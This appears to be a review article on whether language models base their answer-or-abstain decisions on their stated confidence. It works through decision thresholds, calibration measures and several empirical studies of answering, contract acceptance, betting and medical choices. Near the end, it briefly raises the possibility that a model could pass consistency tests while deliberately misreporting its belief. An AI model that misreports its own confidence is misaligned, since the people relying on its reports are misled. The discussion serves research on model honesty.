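# Whether language models act on their own stated confidence, and what makes elicited confidence change decisions

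## What would it mean for a model to act on its stated confidence?

A person or a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can give a probability that their own answer is correct. This number is their stated confidence, which papers on models often call verbal or verbalized confidence. Much of the research on it is about whether the number is accurate. A separate question is whether it has any bearing on what the person or model does next, such as whether they answer or decline, take on a task or pass it up, or follow advice or ignore it.

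Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, takes away ten for a wrong one and gives nothing for "I don't know". A model that has read these rules reports that it is 60% sure of its answer and submits it anyway. At 60% confidence, it should expect to lose an average of 3.4 points by answering, whereas "I don't know" would score zero. The 60% may still be accurate, in the sense that the model is right six times in ten when it reports that figure. A model can therefore report its confidence accurately without basing its choice on it.

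### Confidence in words and confidence in probabilities

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. A model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability the model gives to the option it chose, which is called log-probability confidence. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call this kind of confidence implicit and the kind a model puts into words explicit. For open-ended questions, they describe using a second prompt to ask the model whether its answer is true, then taking the probability of "true" as against "false" as the confidence.

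A model's stated confidence can differ from the probability it assigns to its answer, since the stated confidence is itself generated text. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. To get stated confidence, they showed each model its own earlier answer and had it pick one of ten classes running from "No chance" to "Almost certain". For the other measure, they took the probability of the chosen option and adjusted it by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single constant. They tuned this constant until confidence matched accuracy on a separate set of questions. Temperature scaling makes all the probabilities more or less extreme without changing which option comes first. Kumaran and colleagues also treat the ranking of answers by confidence across questions as unaffected, but this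 is strictly true only with two options. With more, some questions can change places in the ranking.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence numbers can be good in two different ways. Calibration is how closely they match the frequency of right answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains it with the statistician Philip Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. When the forecast is a 70% chance of rain, it should rain about 70% of the time. Discrimination, which Steyvers and Peters call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well the numbers separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever their average level.

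Suppose two hypothetical models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first reports 60% confidence on every question. It is perfectly calibrated, but it has no discrimination, because its confidence can't be used to tell the 40 errors from the right answers. The second reports 99% confidence on the 60 questions it gets right and 95% on the 40 it gets wrong. Its discrimination is perfect, because every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, but it is overconfident, with an average confidence of 97.4% and an accuracy of 60%.

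The standard measures rank these models differently. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. With ten equal bins, it is 0 for the model that always reports 60% and 0.374 for the overconfident one. The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC) is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. It favours the overconfident model, which scores a perfect 1, while the first model scores 0.5, the same as chance. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, so it reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is 0.24 for the first model and 0.36 for the overconfident one, where lower is better. Yet the overconfident model is easier to repair, because anyone with a few marked answers could learn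 to read its 95% as "wrong", whereas relabelling a constant 60% would not help separate right answers from wrong ones.

### The decision threshold

To say whether a choice fits a number, one also needs the payoffs. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong one cost λ points (the penalty) and abstaining earn 0. With confidence *c*, answering pays at least as well as abstaining when

c·1 + (1 − c)(−λ) ≥ 0.

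Multiplying out gives c(1 + λ) − λ ≥ 0, and so

c ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, which is 0.5 with a penalty of 1 and 10/11 (about 0.909) with a penalty of 10. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should reject a case.

With no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* criticizes ordinary right-or-wrong grading for this reason. It proposes choosing a threshold *t* first, stating it in the instructions, and setting the penalty at t/(1 − t). A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.) India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT similarly took off marks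 for wrong answers, and candidates were told about the deduction.

Other payoffs need only a small extension. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, write +α for a right answer, −β for a wrong one and +γ for abstaining. Answering is then worthwhile when αc − β(1 − c) ≥ γ, that is, when

c ≥ (β + γ)/(α + β).

With the payoffs that Zong and colleagues mainly use (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining), the threshold for answering is 0.7; without the reward for abstaining it would be 0.5. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, give zero points for abstaining and vary the other two payoffs. With 1 point for a right answer and 8 points off for a wrong one, the threshold is 0.889, so a model with 95% confidence should answer and expect 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 points. With 8 points for a right answer and 1 point off for a wrong one, the threshold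 falls to 0.111. A model should never decline under those payoffs, because the questions have four options and even a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right.

Under Moon's rule, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns *t*, so the general form gives a threshold of exactly *t*. This is equivalent to a rule that penalizes wrong answers, because adding the same number to every payoff, or multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, doesn't change the threshold. For example, when *t* is 0.75, subtracting 0.75 from every payoff and multiplying by four gives +1 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which is the familiar penalty of 3.

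All of this assumes that the aim is to maximize expected score, and that the penalty for errors changes the threshold but not the confidence. If a model lowered its stated confidence from 80% to 50% because the penalty had increased, anyone who then applied the threshold would count the penalty twice.

### Four questions, two penalties

Suppose a model reports confidences of 0.97, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 on four questions. The table shows the expected score for answering each one, calculated from those confidences, and how much the model loses by answering when it should have abstained.

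| Stated confidence | Expected score, λ = 1 | Best choice, λ = 1 | Expected score, λ = 10 | Best choice, λ = 10 | Regret of answering, λ = 10 | The same, divided by 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | +0.94 | answer | +0.67 | answer | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | answer | −0.1 | abstain | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 0.7 | +0.4 | answer | −2.3 | abstain | 2.3 | 0.209 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | abstain | −5.6 | abstain | 5.6 | 0.509 |

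The last two columns show regret: the expected score lost by a choice compared with the best choice, computed from the chooser's own stated confidence. Its companion is policy consistency, the share of choices that match what the stated confidence and the payoffs recommend. Both measures come from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, who built a test called RiskEval around them. For any choice on the wrong side of the threshold, regret works out as

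(1 + λ) × |c − λ/(1 + λ)|.

Dividing regret by 1 + λ therefore leaves the distance between the confidence and the threshold, which makes results at different penalties comparable. At λ = 1, the only answer the model should not have given is the one at 0.4 confidence, which has a regret of 0.2, or 0.1 after the division. Abstaining can also be a mistake. A model that abstained on the question with 0.97 confidence at λ = 10 would give up 0.67 expected points.

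Suppose the model instead answers all four questions whatever the penalty. Its policy consistency is 75% at λ = 1 and 25% at λ = 10, though its behaviour is the same. High consistency at a low penalty is therefore weak evidence that a model acts on its confidence, since a model that ignores its confidence and always answers will also score high. Testing for this requires varying the penalty and checking whether the model's choices change.

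Consistency also counts answering at 0.9 confidence and answering at 0.4 as equal errors when λ = 10, although the first loses a tenth of a point and the second more than five. Regret distinguishes the two, but it can miss a different failure. If a model reports very high confidence on every question, its confidence is never far below the threshold, so its divided regret stays small even when it should decline every question. At λ = 100, for example, the threshold is 0.990, and answering at 0.97 loses 2.03 points, but the divided regret is only 0.02.

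### From an estimate to a choice

Psychologists split self-assessment into monitoring, judging the state of one's own knowledge, and control, using that judgment to steer behaviour. Zong and colleagues carry the distinction over to models by way of Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith's 1996 work on memory, which describes how people make their reports more accurate by holding back the answers they feel unsure of. Confidence, Zong and colleagues point out, is not itself a policy for abstaining. Something still has to turn it into an action. Laid out in full, the route is

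internal estimate → stated number → comparison with a threshold → answer or abstain.

A model can fail at any step between estimating its confidence, stating it and acting on it. The internal estimate may carry little information about which answers are wrong. Or the estimate may be informative but the model may misreport it, for instance by writing "95%" almost regardless of the estimate. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) separates two standards. A stated number is faithful if it matches the model's internal uncertainty, and calibrated in the usual sense if it matches accuracy. If a model's internal estimate is 90% and it reports 90% but is right 60% of the time, its report is faithful but badly overconfident.

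A model may also fail to work out the threshold. Deriving 0.909 from "ten points off for a wrong answer" requires expected-value reasoning, which Wu and colleagues treat as a separate skill from answering and estimating confidence. The comparison between confidence and threshold can also be noisy. Kumaran and colleagues describe the chance of abstaining as rising when confidence drops past the threshold, steeply in a strict chooser and gradually in a loose one, so a model with a confidence of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.909 might either answer or abstain. Finally, the model must be able to reply "I don't know". Moon lists this as a separate requirement, alongside having a usable estimate of the probability of being correct and applying the threshold to that probability. An instruction that merely mentions the option can increase abstention even if the model applies no threshold.

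Moon also derives a check that doesn't require access to the estimate. If a model follows the rule and its beliefs stay fixed as the threshold rises, it will never answer a question it declined at a lower threshold, so the share of questions it answers cannot go up. Passing this check doesn't prove that a model follows the rule, since a model that declines every question also passes.

The remedies act on different steps between a model's estimate and its decision. Elicitation, or asking for a confidence rating, affects how the model turns its estimate into a number. Because each token depends only on the text before it, that number can influence the choice only if the model writes it first. A strategy instruction ("answer only if your confidence is above 0.91") supplies the threshold and the comparison but doesn't make the number more accurate. Training can improve the reported number if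 it rewards accuracy, or the choice if it rewards good scores under penalties. Calibration training for people works on the reported number. With an external rule, a program takes over the last two steps by reading the stated number and deciding whether to release the answer. This may improve the score a good deal, but it is then the program, rather than the model, that acts on the model's confidence.

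### Why good numbers and good choices come apart

One of the two invented models that get 60 of 100 questions right always reports 60% confidence. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 10 points, that model should decline every question and score 0. If it answers them all, it gains 60 points and loses 400, for a total of −340, or −3.4 per question. Its calibration is still perfect, and the failure is entirely in how it turns confidence into a choice. Its policy consistency is zero and its regret is 3.4 on every question. An external rule that used its stated confidence to decide when to answer would have prevented the loss.

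The overconfident model, which reports either 99% or 95% confidence, also answers every question and scores −340. But both confidence levels are above the 0.909 threshold, so answering was always the right decision given its stated confidence. Its policy consistency is therefore 100% and its regret is zero, even though its stated confidence implied an average of about +0.71 points per question and it got −3.4. Applying the threshold from outside the model would not change any decision, because both levels exceed it. Recalibration would help. Once marked answers have shown that this model is wrong when it reports 95%, abstaining in those cases raises the score on the same questions to +60.

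Zero regret, then, shows that a model's choices agree with its stated confidence, but not that they depend on it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence may be an imperfect proxy for the model's internal estimate, and that its decisions may fit the internal estimate better than the number it reports. In that case, the internal estimate produces both the number and the choice, so the two could agree nearly always even if changing the number would not change the choice. To act on its stated confidence in the strict sense, a model has to choose differently when the stated number is different and everything else stays the same. This condition is stronger than agreement and harder to measure.

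## Do models' choices follow the confidence they state?

Two studies reached opposite conclusions. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models paid coding jobs and found that the models' choices were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported. With RiskEval, Wang and colleagues found that models keep answering however large the penalty for a mistake. Part of the disagreement comes from the payoffs, which were the same for every coding job but varied widely in RiskEval.

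### Raising the penalty

Wang and colleagues tested ten models on questions from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many academic subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (grade-school maths). Every prompt gave the scoring rule, including the penalty λ and the option to reply "ABSTAIN", and asked for the model's best answer and a numeric confidence. The penalty went up to 100, and nothing else in the prompt changed with it. The prompt never gave the threshold, so models had to work it out. At each penalty, the models got all of GPQA Diamond and 128 questions from each of the other two sets.

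The models kept answering almost every question, even at penalties that should have made them decline most of the harder ones. Their stated confidence stayed about the same, as it should, and so did their accuracy. Policy consistency was high up to a penalty of 5 but fell sharply from 10 onwards, because the models kept answering even though their stated confidence was now often below the threshold for doing so.

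The table gives results for Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above, where the threshold ranges from 0.909 to 0.990. Regret and score (the average number of points per question) are divided by 1 + λ.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalized regret | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.888 | 0.403 | 0.084 | −0.517 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.847 | 0.619 | 0.117 | −0.775 |
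| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 0.256 | 0.159 | −0.537 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.192 | 0.368 | −0.688 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.907 | 0.148 | 0.059 | −0.853 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.772 | 0.274 | 0.135 | −0.842 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.847 | 0.181 | 0.097 | −0.795 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.875 | 0.373 | 0.069 | −0.862 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 0.761 | 0.119 | 0.174 | −0.610 |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 0.935 | 0.492 | 0.025 | −0.790 |

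GPT-5-nano has the largest regret and Qwen3-Next-Think the smallest. Qwen3-Next-Think's regret is small mainly because its stated confidence, 0.935 on average, was usually close to the threshold even when the model should have abstained, so the small regret doesn't show that it acts best on its confidence. Dividing its regret by the share of its choices that went against its stated confidence (0.025/0.508) gives an average distance from the threshold of about 0.05, compared with 0.46 for GPT-5-nano (0.368/0.808). Qwen3-Next-Think also lost more points per question on the exam than GPT-5-nano did, and its expected calibration error of 0.816 implies that only about one in eight of its answers was right.

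Overconfidence can raise policy consistency in the same way. Gemini-2.5-Flash has the highest policy consistency in the table, 0.619. Since the models seldom abstained, most of its consistent decisions must have been answers to questions where its stated confidence was above the threshold. Llama-4-Maverick reached 0.994 on GSM8K, where its mean stated confidence was 0.999.

The clearest evidence that models ignore their stated confidence comes from GPT-5-nano's results on GPQA Diamond. Its confidence was fairly well calibrated there, with an expected calibration error of 0.089 at the high penalties and a mean confidence of 0.675, so bad estimates can't explain its choices. It should have declined nearly every question, but only 0.5% of its choices were consistent with its stated confidence. On GSM8K, the same model reported a mean confidence of 0.811 but was right about 97% of the time. It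 again answered when its confidence was too low to justify answering, but enforcing the confidence threshold with an external rule would have slightly lowered its score.

Two features of the prompt make the results harder to interpret. It asked for the model's "best answer" while also allowing it to abstain, which may have encouraged answering. It also asked for the answer before the confidence, so the stated number can't have influenced the choice unless the model had already settled on it in its reasoning. RiskEval is therefore better at showing whether the number and the choice agree than whether the number could have changed the choice. Adding an instruction to use confidence when deciding made almost no difference, which is some evidence that the prompt's wording doesn't fully explain the results. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were also narrow. All had checkable answers,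 and abstention might work differently in open-ended writing or dialogue.

### A dollar for each working program

Barkan and colleagues had models decide whether to accept each coding task before attempting it. They told each model that it was a software contractor and offered it a series of nine Python tasks. For each one, the model stated its chance of success as a percentage and then, on the same line, answered yes or no to the contract. If it accepted, it wrote the code, earning $1 if the program passed every test and losing $1 if it failed any. Earlier offers, programs, results and the running profit stayed in the conversation.

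To build the series, they collected 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They adjusted the tasks slightly for GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. Nine contracts, each either solvable or not, can come in 2⁹ = 512 patterns, and they used each pattern once, so half the contracts were solvable. A model that accepted everything or declined everything would break even on average, while one that could tell the solvable tasks from the rest would earn 50 cents per contract. Leaving out tasks that only some models could solve probably made solvable tasks easier to identify than they would be in an ordinary mixture of jobs.

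A contract that can gain or lose a dollar is worth accepting at any confidence above 0.5. Barkan and colleagues tested whether any sensible attitude to money could account for the models' choices, rather than holding them to this threshold. They set two conditions. The model should accept contracts above some confidence threshold and decline those below it, and its choices should maximize the expected value of some utility function that rises with profit. A utility function assigns a worth to each level of wealth, so an extra dollar can matter more to someone who has lost money than to someone who is ahead.

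To test the first condition, they grouped the contracts by the model's profit at the time of the offer, from −8 to +8 dollars. For each profit level, they found the threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds correctly classified close to 100% of the choices for every model.

The utility function then follows from the thresholds. At the threshold *p*, a model with profit *w* should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

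p·u(w + 1) + (1 − p)·u(w − 1) = u(w).

The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so they set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 and solved for the other values one at a time. Suppose a model's threshold is 0.8 at every level of profit. At zero profit, the equation is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −4, and losing a dollar lowers utility four times as much as winning one raises it. At a profit of one dollar, the equation gives u(2) = 1.25, so the second dollar adds only a quarter as much utility as the first. Economists call this pattern risk aversion, and every model in the experiment showed some of it.

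Of the two conditions, only the first is much of a test. Rearranging the equation gives

u(w + 1) − u(w) = [(1 − p)/p] × [u(w) − u(w − 1)],

and the factor (1 − p)/p is positive whenever the threshold lies strictly between 0 and 1. If one extra dollar has positive worth, then all of them do, so the fitted utility function is bound to rise with profit. The claim that the models chose rationally therefore depends on how well the thresholds sorted their choices. Here the problem with policy consistency at low penalties returns. A model that accepts nearly every contract will fit a very low threshold almost perfectly, whether or not it uses its stated confidence. The fit is more informative for a model that turns down many contracts.

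A high threshold doesn't necessarily reflect risk aversion either. The prompt instructed models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and warned that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence. A model might require 80% confidence because it was following these instructions, or because it had learned that it succeeds less than 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. If tasks it rates at 80% succeed only half the time, then 0.8 is about the right threshold for a risk-neutral contractor. The fitted utility functions can't distinguish between these explanations.

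The models overestimated their chances of success. Every model's average stated chance stayed above 50% through all nine contracts, despite the failures it had seen. Barkan and colleagues found the models' choices approximately rational given these estimates, but still poor, because overconfidence led the models to accept unsolvable tasks.

More recent models have the same weakness. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three of them to predict their chance of success before starting tasks in a computer terminal. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with publicly available weights, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. Two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success; in 32 attempts each, GLM-5.2 succeeded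 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did. The models couldn't turn tasks down, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have acted on these forecasts.

### Declining more while staying confident

In the contract experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about 50% by the fifth contract, the rate a perfect forecaster would have. Its average stated chance of success fell much less. GPT 4.1 received the same kind of feedback, but its confidence and acceptance rate changed little, and its profit stayed near zero.

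Sonnet 3.5 didn't get better at ranking tasks, since the AUROC of its confidence didn't improve over the nine contracts. But its profit rose, which couldn't have happened if it had declined contracts at random, because half were solvable and a random selection would still break even. It must have used some ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, which it had from the start but used little while it was accepting most contracts.

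A small fall in average confidence can cause a large fall in acceptance if many of the estimates are close to the threshold. Suppose a model rates ten contracts at 82% and accepts anything above 80%. If experience lowers five of the ratings to 78%, the average drops by only 2 points, but the model declines half the contracts. Failure could also raise the threshold without changing the ratings. Barkan and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of strong risk aversion. Their analysis lets the threshold change with profit, but it doesn't separate the effect of having less money from that of having just seen a program fail.

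GPT 4.5 and the other Sonnet models also learned to be much more profitable, again mostly by accepting fewer contracts. More capable models tended to do better, but Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than all the Sonnets.

Barkan and colleagues list several limits. They turned off hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve the task before giving its advance estimate. The results may therefore not carry over to models that reason before they decide. They had no human contractors for comparison. They also allow that a reported number may not be the "true confidence" behind a decision, but they take the close fit between number and choice as a sign that the reports are reliable. That fit could equally arise if one internal estimate produced both the number and the choice.

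### One threshold or many

A single model could produce both results. Suppose it accepts contracts and answers questions whenever its confidence is above 0.8, whatever the payoffs. In the contract experiment, a fitted threshold would classify all its choices correctly, and they would count as rational for a risk-averse contractor. In RiskEval, its choices would start to go wrong once the penalty raised the optimal threshold well above 0.8. Barkan and colleagues tested whether choices follow a threshold, while Wang and colleagues tested whether the threshold changes with the penalty as it should. At a penalty of 1, where RiskEval's payoffs match those of the contracts, the models Wang and colleagues tested were also mostly consistent.

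Part of the disagreement remains. Some models in the contract experiment turned down about half of the contracts they were offered, whereas RiskEval's models almost never abstained. The models in the contract experiment wrote their confidence before deciding, and decided before doing any work. They had also seen themselves fail, and their instructions encouraged them to decline. Any of these differences might matter, and the two studies also used largely different models. Offering the same contracts with a $10 penalty for failure would show whether the models' thresholds for accepting respond to the stakes.

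Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a similar test using models' forecasts about the world instead of their confidence in their own work. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, which are much newer than those in RiskEval. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average result. Each task had 500 cases, and each case had 16 prompts, of which one asked for a numeric probability and thirteen asked for a decision.

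Twelve of the decision prompts came in matched sets of three. One version gave the probability above which the model should act. Another offered a bet that would gain *r* points if the event occurred and lose 1 point if it didn't. The third described missing a real case as *r* times as bad as a false alarm. Acting is the better choice in all three versions when the probability is above 1/(*r* + 1). With *r* at 2, 4, 9 and 19, the thresholds were 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

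Smolin and Wilder then looked for a single number per case, which they call the model's belief, that could account for all 16 of the model's responses. For each prompt, they estimated the belief at which the model was equally likely to act or not. If the model followed the terms it was given, this belief would equal the threshold. Of the three models they plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B were further off, and their own thresholds depended on the wording. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to place a bet than to take the same action under equivalent instructions. These effects were largely absent in the strongest model.

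At least one recent model, then, changes its threshold when the terms change, including when it has to derive the threshold from a bet or from the costs of errors. That counts against treating RiskEval's result as a fixed property of language models, but it doesn't overturn the result, because these thresholds were all between 5% and 33%, whereas RiskEval's failures came at 91% and above. The choices also differed in kind. Wang and colleagues suspect that models have a deep-seated tendency to answer whatever they are asked, but that tendency may not affect a decision about whether to screen a patient, since either choice is an answer.

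### Bets against the stated forecast

Older models did much worse at betting. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all opened after the models' training data ended. Each model gave a probability for each event. In a separate prompt, the model was shown the market's probability and asked to bet part of $100.

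The right bet depends on the goal. To maximize expected winnings, a model should stake everything on whichever side the market underprices. To maximize the expected logarithm of its wealth, it should follow the Kelly criterion, which says to stake the fraction (p − q)/(1 − q) on "Yes" when the model's own probability *p* for "Yes" is higher than the market's *q*. If *p* is 35% and *q* is 25%, the model should stake about $13.30 out of $100. Pal and colleagues tried both goals. They also checked whether each model bet on the right side, so that a model wouldn't fail just because its stake was the wrong size.

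Under either goal, each model bet on the side favoured by its stated probability in at most 79% of cases, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. With the Kelly goal, most models would have been closer to the right stake if they had bet nothing. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the reason, at least for the stronger models. When the event was a fair coin toss, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash bet exactly the right amount, and every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side.

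The bets weren't random either, since the sides a model chose under the two goals had a correlation of about 85–90%. The model may have based its bets on a new estimate rather than the probability it had reported earlier. The betting prompt told it to form its own probability before comparing it with the market, but by then it had already seen the market's figure. If that figure changed its forecast, its bet could have matched the new estimate but gone against the old one, and the comparison used only the old one. Pal and colleagues say that some of the inconsistency may come from poor methods of extracting confidence.

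Smolin and Wilder have evidence that estimates do shift between conversations. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The probabilities also generally predicted decisions better when the probability and the decision followed the same reasoning. An experiment that takes the probability from one conversation and the decision from another can therefore understate how closely the two agree within a single conversation.

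Better-calibrated models didn't reliably bet better. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between calibration and how close the bets came to the right amount was 0.25 and 0.11 under the two goals for stated confidence, and −0.46 and −0.25 for log-probability confidence. Seven models are too few to establish that calibration makes betting worse, but these results don't support the idea that improving calibration improves betting.

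Pal and colleagues also looked at whether models stand by an answer when a user says it is wrong. A model that acts on its confidence should defend its surer answers more often. They scored this from −1 to +1, with +1 for a model that always becomes more likely to stick to its answer as its confidence rises. Using log-probability confidence, GPT-4o scored 0.836 on average over four sets of questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.436. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.039 overall and −0.891 on short factual questions, where it gave way more often on the answers it was surer of. These scores don't measure whether the models would have acted on confidence they stated in words.

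### Information the number leaves out

A model's choices can also be better informed than the probability it reports. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested for this with medical cases. They gave models evidence about a patient and asked, in separate conversations, for the probability of a disease and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They tested GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four sets of cases covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children.

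The prompts named no payoffs, so Yamin and colleagues had no threshold to check the decisions against. They worked out two conditions that should hold whatever payoffs the model uses. First, as the model's stated probability of illness rises, its choices should shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. Second, for an observer who already knows the stated probability, the choice should not help predict whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives several patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only some of them. If those it diagnoses have the disease more often than the others, its choices reflect information missing from the stated probability.

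The choices mostly moved in the right direction. Of the 16 combinations of model and medical condition, nine clearly satisfied the first requirement and six more were compatible with it. Only Llama 4 Scout on the fever cases violated it. But all 16 combinations failed the second requirement, and recalibrating the stated probabilities did not change this. For Llama 4 Scout, knowing the choice as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 15% on average. For the other three models the reduction was 5% or 6%, and for two of them the margin of error included zero.

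In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, the strongest models' stated probabilities left out even less. Predictions from a single numeric report improved on chance by over 90% as much as predictions from all the other responses combined. The share was considerably lower for weaker models. However, both experiments used only what the models wrote. Yamin and colleagues point out that a model could pass their two tests while deliberately misreporting its belief, because passing means only that it behaves indistinguishably from a decision maker who holds the reported probability.

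## Does confidence inside the model cause it to answer or abstain?

A model's choices can match its confidence because both depend on something else, such as how hard the question looks. Kumaran and colleagues tested several explanations of this kind. They then altered the activity inside a model to see whether it abstained more or less. Phase 1 of their experiment measures confidence, Phase 2 lets the models abstain, and Phase 3 intervenes on the internal activity. (A fourth phase gives the models explicit confidence thresholds.)

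### Measuring confidence before a model can abstain

Phase 1 used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, each turned into a multiple-choice question with four options. For example, one question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options are the right name, Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate". The models had to reply with the number of an option and couldn't abstain. The main measure of confidence came from the log-probability of the chosen option, after temperature scaling. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right.

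Including an option to abstain would have distorted this measurement by taking probability away from the other options. If GPT-4o gave its best answer only 40% on a list that included abstaining, the low figure could reflect either doubt about the answer or an inclination to abstain, so using it to predict abstention would be partly circular.

Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore 69.1%, a small gain over Phase 1 given that it declined more than half the questions. If GPT-4o was equally accurate on the same answered questions in Phase 1, it must have got about 60% of the declined questions right in that phase, so by abstaining it gave up many correct answers.

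The other three models also did better on the questions they chose to answer, but they differed widely in how often they abstained. The last column shows the confidence at which each model was as likely to abstain as to answer.

| Model | Accuracy, Phase 1 | Abstained, Phase 2 | Accuracy on answered questions, Phase 2 | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
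| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74.2% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 67.5% |

The accuracies on answered questions are calculated from the paper's counts of right, wrong and declined questions. The paper's own figures for Gemma (60.5%) and Qwen (73.1%) don't match those counts.

### The logistic model and its rivals

The implied thresholds come from a logistic regression, which turns confidence into a probability of abstaining:

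Pr(abstain) = σ((T − C)/τ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here *C* is the confidence from Phase 1, *T* is the threshold and τ, the policy temperature, sets how gradual the change from answering to abstaining is. When *C* equals *T*, the probability is one half. GPT-4o's threshold was about 0.77 and its policy temperature about 0.20, so the model predicts that it will abstain 79% of the time at 0.5 confidence, 34% at 0.9 and still 27% at 0.97. (The coefficients that the paper prints for confidence alone would put the threshold at 56%. That is hard to square with GPT-4o declining over half the questions, since its average confidence should have been close to its 64% accuracy.)

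The prompt specified no payoffs. GPT-4o behaved roughly as though a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost about 3.3, since a threshold of 77% would be right for those payoffs.

Kumaran and colleagues compared confidence with three other predictors of abstention. The first was the question's difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o answered it correctly over 20 runs with the options in different positions. The second was a retrieval score, which measured how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, as a sign of how easily the relevant knowledge could be found. The third was a set of ten numbers summarizing the question's wording and topic.

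Pseudo-R² measures how well each factor predicts abstention, from 0 (no better than knowing the overall abstention rate) to 1 (perfect prediction). Confidence alone scored 0.106, compared with 0.019 for difficulty, 0.017 for wording and topic, and 0.005 for the retrieval score. Adding difficulty to confidence barely improved predictions of when GPT-4o abstained. This is good evidence that GPT-4o wasn't simply declining questions that it usually gets wrong.

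The other two rival predictors were measured less well. The retrieval failed for 320 of the 1,000 questions, which all received a score of zero, and the ten numbers kept only 23% of the variation in the original description of each question. A better measure of topic or familiarity might have explained more of the abstention. Even with every predictor included, pseudo-R² reached only 0.139. Pseudo-R² tends to be lower than the ordinary R² of linear regression, but much of GPT-4o's abstention is still unexplained.

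Phase 1 confidence may also imperfectly measure the model's confidence when it chooses whether to answer. GPT-4o's Phase 1 answer was still its preferred real option in 82.0% of Phase 2 trials, but in all four models the probabilities of the real options changed more on questions the model declined. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as the model reassessing its answer when confidence is low. The larger changes could also occur because low-confidence answers are more sensitive to any change in the prompt.

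### What choosing "5" meant

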